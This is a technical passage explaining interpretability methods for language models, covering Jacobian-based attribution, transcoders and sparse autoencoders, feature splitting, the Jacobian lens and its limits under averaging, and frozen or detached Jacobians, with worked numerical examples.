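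Jacobians from different inputs can provide more information. Take a layer with as many neurons as dimensions, weight matrices that have inverses, and a smooth nonlinearity whose slopes are never zero. Its Jacobians at inputs A and B are W₂D_AW₁ and W₂D_BW₁, where D_A and D_B hold the neurons' slopes. Then

J_A J_B⁻¹ = W₂ (D_A D_B⁻¹) W₂⁻¹

The columns of W₂ are the eigenvectors of this matrix, so two Jacobians are enough to recover each neuron's output direction if every neuron's slope changes by a different factor. If the layer is linear, the slopes never change and the matrix is the identity, so attribution is exact but the choice of features is undetermined. Even when this calculation works, it recovers individual neurons, not features spread over several neurons. Evidence about those features has to come from elsewhere, such as which directions are active together on real text.

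### Switching connections off

A penalty weakens weak connections further but doesn't determine which of them to count. In a preliminary project on the six-layer model Pythia-70M, a researcher removed weak connections outright. The researcher trained cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for attention, and gave every virtual weight a switch that training could turn off, with a penalty for each switch left on. Each switch has the same setting for every text, so a connection that is off is never used.

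The researcher started from the premise that a feature in an ordinary SAE is slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier features, whose weak effects can add up to a large total. Reconstruction became worse as the number of connections fell, whereas switching off the tail should do little harm if it were only interference. This might mean that parts of the tail are useful, but the dictionaries had other problems. Many features were never active, and errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection switched on.

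In the version with about 100 connections per feature, the researcher examined the first few working features in several layers without selecting the best ones. Most were readable. One represented capitalised words after "of", although it had 169 incoming connections. Another had no discernible pattern. The connections often made sense, but the researcher doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs. The researcher expected a clear benefit only below about 20 connections per feature.

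The researcher expects training to switch off the connections between features that are never active together. The connections that remain can be negative, so the method can represent inhibition. The method copies attention patterns from the original model without simplifying them.

### Feature splitting

The project also found feature splitting, where a dictionary learns many specific features when one broad feature would be enough. For example, an output feature might have connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of other animals because the dictionary has no "animal" feature.

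Suppose u is a direction for animals in general, and each specific animal feature has the decoder direction 0.8u + 0.6v, where v is different for each animal and perpendicular to u and to every other animal's v. An output feature that reads along u then has a virtual weight of 0.8 from every animal feature. If a researcher has labelled this output feature "cat" because cats appear in most of its top examples, its connections from "elephant" and "lizard" look unrelated, even though all the animal features send it the same signal along u. The dictionary has made this shared structure harder to recognise.

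A researcher can detect it from the decoder directions. Any two of these animal features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and subtracting the shared part along u removes their connections to the output. Interference can also come from a shared direction, so the researcher would still need to check whether the signal along u reduces the model's loss.

A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bushnaq has argued that a model may use both the broad direction and the specific ones, depending on the context, and an SAE can't easily represent both. Suppose the model represents an elephant as u + v, where u is the animal direction. A dictionary with one feature for u and another for u + v would reconstruct 2u + v when both have an activation of 1, counting u twice, and training penalises that error. One partial remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries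 so that the smaller ones have to work without the larger ones. This favours broad features. Another is to group the split features by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs.

### How accurately replacement layers match the Jacobian

The Jacobian between two SAEs passes through the real MLP layer. A transcoder replaces that layer, so its Jacobian can be sparse and readable but wrong. One way to check is to compute the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, over all their entries, at the same input.

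Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison in the 18-layer research model of *Circuit Tracing*. They tested transcoders against their sparse mixtures of linear transforms, which compute

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

Here φ is a nonlinearity, and each transform t has a direction eₜ and a threshold bₜ that determine when it is active. An active transform multiplies the layer's input by the matrix UₜVₜ. This lets it write in different directions for different inputs, whereas a transcoder feature always writes along one fixed direction. For example, transcoders represent addition with separate features for cases such as 6 + 9, but other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations could do the arithmetic.

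With the same number of active units, the transforms matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and their agreement declined less as the replacements became larger. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to rank. A transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, whereas 50 active transforms of rank 32 can produce a Jacobian of rank up to 1,600.

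Despite the better match, the pairs of SAE features that these linear transforms connected most strongly were hard to interpret. The researchers had more success when they labelled the edges of attribution graphs with the transforms that carried them. But many edges passed through transforms that respond to common words such as "is", and some transforms seemed redundant, as when a "France" transform carried input from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

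Unreadable pairs remained after a more faithful method replaced the transcoder, which counts against transcoder errors as the main source of mixed attribution. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the features on both sides came from ordinary SAEs and could themselves be artefacts. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and traced their agreement with the original layers to a distinct group of features. The encoder and decoder directions of each of these "neuron features" closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations.

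At layer 22 of the same model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone had the same similarity, while the remaining features together had only about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 is low because, even with the best rescaling, such a Jacobian would account for only 0.3² = 9% of the squared size of the true one.

Rank explains only part of this gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a sparsified MLP, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons, with the same number of neurons as the transcoder has active features. In late layers, the sparsified MLP's similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's. They also calculated the highest score that any replacement of the same rank could achieve, and the sparsified MLP achieved most of it.

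Although a layer's Jacobian is a sum over its neurons, a feature spread over several neurons can also score well at matching it, as the constructed network with a French feature on ten neurons showed. The low score of the features that aren't copies of neurons is therefore evidence that many of them don't correspond to the layer's mechanism at these inputs.

### A few neurons can dominate the score

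Cosine similarity gives the most weight to a matrix's largest components. Suppose a Jacobian is the sum of one component of size 20 and 300 components of size 1, all perpendicular to one another. Its squared size is 400 + 300 = 700. A replacement that reproduces only the large component has a cosine similarity to the Jacobian of 20/√700 = 0.76, while one that reproduces only the 300 small components has a similarity of √300/√700 = 0.65.

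Shabalin and Piotrowski encountered this problem in Gemma 3, which normalises each MLP layer's output and multiplies every dimension by a learned scale. The public transcoders reproduce the output after this step. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features that point along the vector of scales dominated the similarity between Jacobians. They therefore divided the scale out before comparing the Jacobians. Without this correction, the score could depend mainly on whether a transcoder has captured a handful of strong neurons, and would reveal little about the weaker connections that make up most of a mixed attribution.

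### Features that return after retraining

Another check on the features is to retrain with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed, each with about 262,000 features. Only about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Many of the unmatched features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training.

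The result was even clearer for SAEs on the MLP layer's output, where 83.4% of features aligned with a neuron had a match under the other seed, compared with 1.2% of the rest. A connection through an unaligned feature is a poor candidate for the model's own mechanism, unless a combination of features in the other seed's dictionary reproduces the connection, as Li found in some cases.

The result depends on the type of transcoder, however. With a JumpReLU rule, which gives each feature its own threshold, about 67,000 features had a match but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski haven't explained what these features represent. Some could reflect real structure that no single neuron shows.

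### Accuracy beyond small changes

Jacobian similarity measures only the response to very small changes, so testing the model's predictions is also important. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in MLP layers and trained a linear map to correct the output. Replacing the layers with transcoders changed the model's predictions more, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

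They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier research had found 28 important neurons in one layer. Three public transcoders contained neuron features for these neurons, and ablating those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition problems from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the layer's output but had no strong effect. An attribution graph could easily include both kinds of feature.

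Some concepts have no neuron of their own, so neurons aren't always the better choice. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the selected feature's top example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron's almost never did.

In another of their examples, a transcoder comes close to resolving a mixed attribution. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons that also respond to unrelated things are active in layer 22, and no single neuron represents the colour. Attribution to neurons would therefore list apparently unrelated causes. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. On tokens where one of these features is active, the activations of the neuron closest to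 it also form a cluster separate from that neuron's activations for unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate some of the meanings that neurons mix, but they are uncertain whether the model itself represents "red" in this way.

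## Averaging the Jacobian and freezing nonlinearities

Researchers can also change the derivative instead of the model, either by averaging the Jacobian over many texts or by treating some of the network's nonlinear parts as constants.

### Why one text is not enough

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and a later output equals the first coordinate. On a text where the activation is (3, 4), gradient times input correctly gives the first coordinate a score of 3 and the second a score of 0. But if the layer has no preferred axes, a researcher could choose an axis along the activation, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation is 5 on that axis and 0 on the perpendicular one. The output's slope along the chosen axis is 0.6, so that axis receives the entire score of 5 × 0.6 = 3. On another text, where the activation is (4, −3), an axis in the direction (0.8, −0.6) would receive the entire score.

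The Apollo Research team noticed this odd consequence of integrated gradients, which would make every activation vector its own feature. Only comparing several texts shows that the network uses the same coordinate each time, so the team looked for a small set of directions that the network reuses on many inputs.

A commenter objected that a search for general patterns loses behaviour that is specific to particular cases. The team replied that they needed only the strength of each interaction, and that a sensitive enough threshold would keep connections that matter on just a few texts. The single-text problem is also less serious for SAE features, because the dictionary fixes their directions in advance and a researcher can't choose new axes for each text.

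### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses averaging to study Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

The calculation starts from the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change there affects the final layer's residual stream at the same position and at every later one. For each affected position t′, a Jacobian describes that effect. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over source positions, affected positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used to train language models:

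J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

This gives one matrix per layer. To predict a token, the model normalises its final vector and takes the dot product with a vector u for that token, which is a row of the unembedding matrix. Passing u backwards through the average Jacobian gives the token's lens vector at layer ℓ:

v = J_ℓᵀu

The dot product of v with an activation gives the token's score, apart from the normalisation. Sorting the scores produces the list of words.

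*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v is also the best direction for steering the model towards the token, to first order and on average across contexts, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. But v may still work poorly in a particular context.

The lens traces effects forward from an activation to the model's outputs and doesn't attribute a feature to its inputs, so it can't explain why an output feature became active. It could still help with mixed attribution by improving the labels. Gurnee and colleagues also use lens vectors to describe the directions of SAE features, and these descriptions include effects on later tokens, which *ADAG* found missing from the usual labels. Two input features with unrelated top examples might promote the same words later in the text.

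### Comparison with the logit lens

The logit lens is an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that it agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gives readable words where the logit lens doesn't, although even the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers found the logit lens useful but somewhat less reliable than the Jacobian lens.

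The tuned lens instead trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's output. On problems with an unstated intermediate step, it tended to show the answer rather than that step. Like the probes that Guo and colleagues tested, a trained map can use any correlation between the activation and the answer.

In a small replication on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens did. A few directions in the average Jacobian were about ten times as strong as the direct path through the residual stream, and they favoured grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ corrected this. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. However, the Jacobian lens is also meant to identify words that the model might output later, which next-token accuracy does not measure.

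### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the readings by swapping an activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for two concepts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

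Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept, and that the swap does not work just because the "spider" vector already contains part of the answer "8".

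The swap was less reliable when several tasks used the same concept. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split each vector into a part made from 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed, the remainder's effect fell to 6%.

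A word in the lens isn't necessarily a cause of the current output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model had to keep lines to a consistent width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

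### Independent reviews and replications

Anthropic published outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, some of which are about consciousness. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, examined the method in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results compelling and calls the lens a "useful (but limited)" tool.

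Nanda considers the lens a crude approximation to that working memory. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and he expects noise and false positives. He recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also says the lens mainly finds the variables a model stores, rather than the algorithm that computes them.

He and two students reproduced the main kinds of result on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. He notes that in the original paper's tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave respectable results. Many of the directions the lens finds must therefore be fairly consistent across texts.

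*JLence*, a reimplementation on four small Qwen and Gemma models, checked the Jacobian against the effect of small changes and found agreement to within about 1–2%. This confirms the calculation but not the interpretation of the words. In a preregistered test, another user tried to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the user had set in advance.

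### What averaging cancels and what it erases

Suppose a connection has a slope of +1 or −1 at random on each text. Over 1,000 texts, its average slope will typically have a magnitude of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, while a connection with a constant slope of 0.1 still averages 0.1. Averaging shrinks the context-specific noise and keeps the consistent effect. In the GPT-2 medium replication, the error in the average Jacobian fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, as this calculation predicts. The error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same precision.

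But a slope may change sign for a systematic reason. A feature for praise might raise the score of "good" in sincere texts and lower it by the same amount in texts marked as sarcastic. If half the texts were sarcastic, the average effect would be zero, even though the feature has a strong and predictable effect on every text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a formula for how much of an effect survives. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the average response is

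‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the response over all contexts and later positions. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction that remains after averaging over contexts. In the praise example, ρ_c is zero, so the lens misses the feature however large a is. The formula also explains why the lens responds more strongly to a document's topic, which affects many later words in the same way, than to grammatical details that change from word to word.

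None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v, so a direction can have a large, consistent effect on the output even if activations vary little along it. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

The average Jacobian may also not resemble the Jacobian on any single text. If the network passes on only the first of two directions for half the texts and only the second for the other half, the average Jacobian passes on both at half strength, which the network never does. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the singular values and vectors of the average differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

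The formula itself was tested only on toy problems, in which two-layer transformers tracked several hidden quantities. The lens mostly ranked these quantities in the order the theory predicted. One quantity had its displayed value reversed at random half the time, which should have given it a context coherence of zero. Its context coherence in the transformer was much higher, so trained networks may represent information more consistently across contexts than the ideal solution requires.

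In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the average Jacobian as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future outputs. They prove that the two are equal if the activations are Gaussian. For example, if h is Gaussian with mean zero, the average slope of ReLU(h) and the slope of its best-fitting line are both ½.

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in language models are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. Suppose h is close to −0.1 on 99% of tokens and close to 10 on the rest. The average slope of ReLU(h) is 0.01, because the neuron is on only 1% of the time. But the best-fitting line runs from (−0.1, 0) to (10, 10) and has a slope of 0.99. A sparse feature behaves similarly, so averaging can give almost no weight to a connection that matters greatly when the model uses it.

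Yan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors due to nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations both shrink towards the final layers, which may explain why the lens fails in early ones. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's squared size. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or to the next few tokens, while others involve positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. They report that keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readings considerably.

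*JLD* (2026), which adapts the lens to an image model, averages the squared response to each direction so that positive and negative responses can't cancel. In the praise example, squaring would preserve the feature's full importance, but it wouldn't show that praise raises the score of "good" in some texts and lowers it in others.

Averaging also fails to remove interference from fixed overlaps between features. If two feature directions in the residual stream have a cosine similarity of 0.1, their virtual weight is 0.1 on every text, so the average is also 0.1. A useful connection with a slope of 1 on 1% of texts would average 0.01. Ranking connections by their average derivative would therefore put the interference above the useful connection. This interference is one reason Ameisen and colleagues also needed activity statistics for their global weights.

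### Freezing attention and normalisation

By contrast, the transcoder-based attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues each describe a single prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt.

An attention head computes a weighted sum over the tokens it reads:

output = Σₛ pₛ W xₛ

Here xₛ is the vector of token s, W is a fixed matrix and pₛ is the attention weight, which also depends on the vectors. If the attention weights keep their values from the prompt, the output is linear in the vectors. Normalisation is also linear if the number it divides by stays fixed.

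Because the graph treats the attention weights as constants, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token instead of another. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and copies a value of 1 from the first and 0 from the second, so its output is 0.5. If removing a feature would shift the weights to 0.1 on the first token and 0.9 on the second, the output would fall to 0.1. With attention frozen, that feature scores zero if it affects only the weights. When a relevant feature acts mainly by directing attention, the graph leaves it out and may show only inputs that look unrelated.

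Freezing normalisation hides a different kind of effect. The function in the example below is the first coordinate of a vector divided by its length, x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²). At (3, 4), it equals 0.6.

| Input | Fall in output when removed | Score with the full derivative | Score with the length frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| x₂ = 4 | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | | 0 | 0.6 |

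The frozen scores add up to the output, but they leave out how x₂ reduces it by making the vector longer. The full derivative's scores include this suppression but add up to zero. Neither rule is best in every respect, as the "it is" feature in GELU-1L also showed. The two rules differ less when no single feature makes up much of the vector.

Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the Jacobian lens with attention frozen, and their qualitative results didn't change. The average effect of an activation on the model's words may therefore depend little on changes in attention. The same may not be true of an attribution between two features on one prompt. Freezing attention also doesn't show whether the transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the layers they replace.

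### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied freezing to whole language models without replacing any layers. His method computes a "detached" Jacobian, which treats certain nonlinear terms as constants when taking derivatives: the attention weights, the number each normalisation step divides by, and one factor of each MLP neuron's nonlinearity. The model's weights and output stay the same.

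The many language models without bias terms then have an exact linear form for each input. If xᵢ is the vector of input token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian, the model's final output vector is

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the error in this reconstruction was about one millionth of the output's standard deviation at ordinary numerical precision. Golden reports the same linearity in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output.

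He then examined the singular vectors of these matrices for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". A few directions accounted for most of each matrix. On the output side, they often corresponded to "most" and "one". On the input side, they corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", but also to tokens with no clear relation to the text. In intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens included programming terms such as "PushButton". Related and unrelated tokens therefore appear together even when the reconstruction is almost perfect. But singular vectors must be perpendicular, so some of the unrelated tokens may come from this constraint rather than the model's own features.

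Exact reconstruction at one input is a weak requirement, because for any nonzero input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, whatever mechanism produced y. The detached Jacobian is much more informative because it comes from the model's own weights, but it still depends on what we choose to freeze.

The neurons in Llama's MLP layers illustrate this. Each one computes

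u × sigmoid(u) × z

where u and z are two different weighted sums of the layer's input, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If u = 2 and z = 3, the neuron's output is about 5.3. Golden freezes u × sigmoid(u), so the entire 5.3 goes to the features that feed z. Freezing z and sigmoid(u) would instead give it all to the features that feed u. Both versions reconstruct the output exactly, but they name different causes. Setting either u or z to zero would reduce the output to zero, so a correct account needs both.

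The reconstruction also doesn't predict the model's output on another input. Golden notes that the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the original input. He argues that this matters less for language models because their real inputs are always whole tokens, with nothing in between. But replacing "Marin" with another place name also produces a real input, and each token's matrix depends on the entire text, so predicting the new output would require computing all the matrices again.

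Golden also used the matrices for steering. He took one from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to a different text and mixed the result into the model's activations. In one example, Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The examples show that the matrix can influence the model, but Golden gives no success rate or comparison with other steering methods. They also suggest that the matrix contains much of the original text's answer, since a general rule for completing phrases would have produced a continuation that suited the new text.
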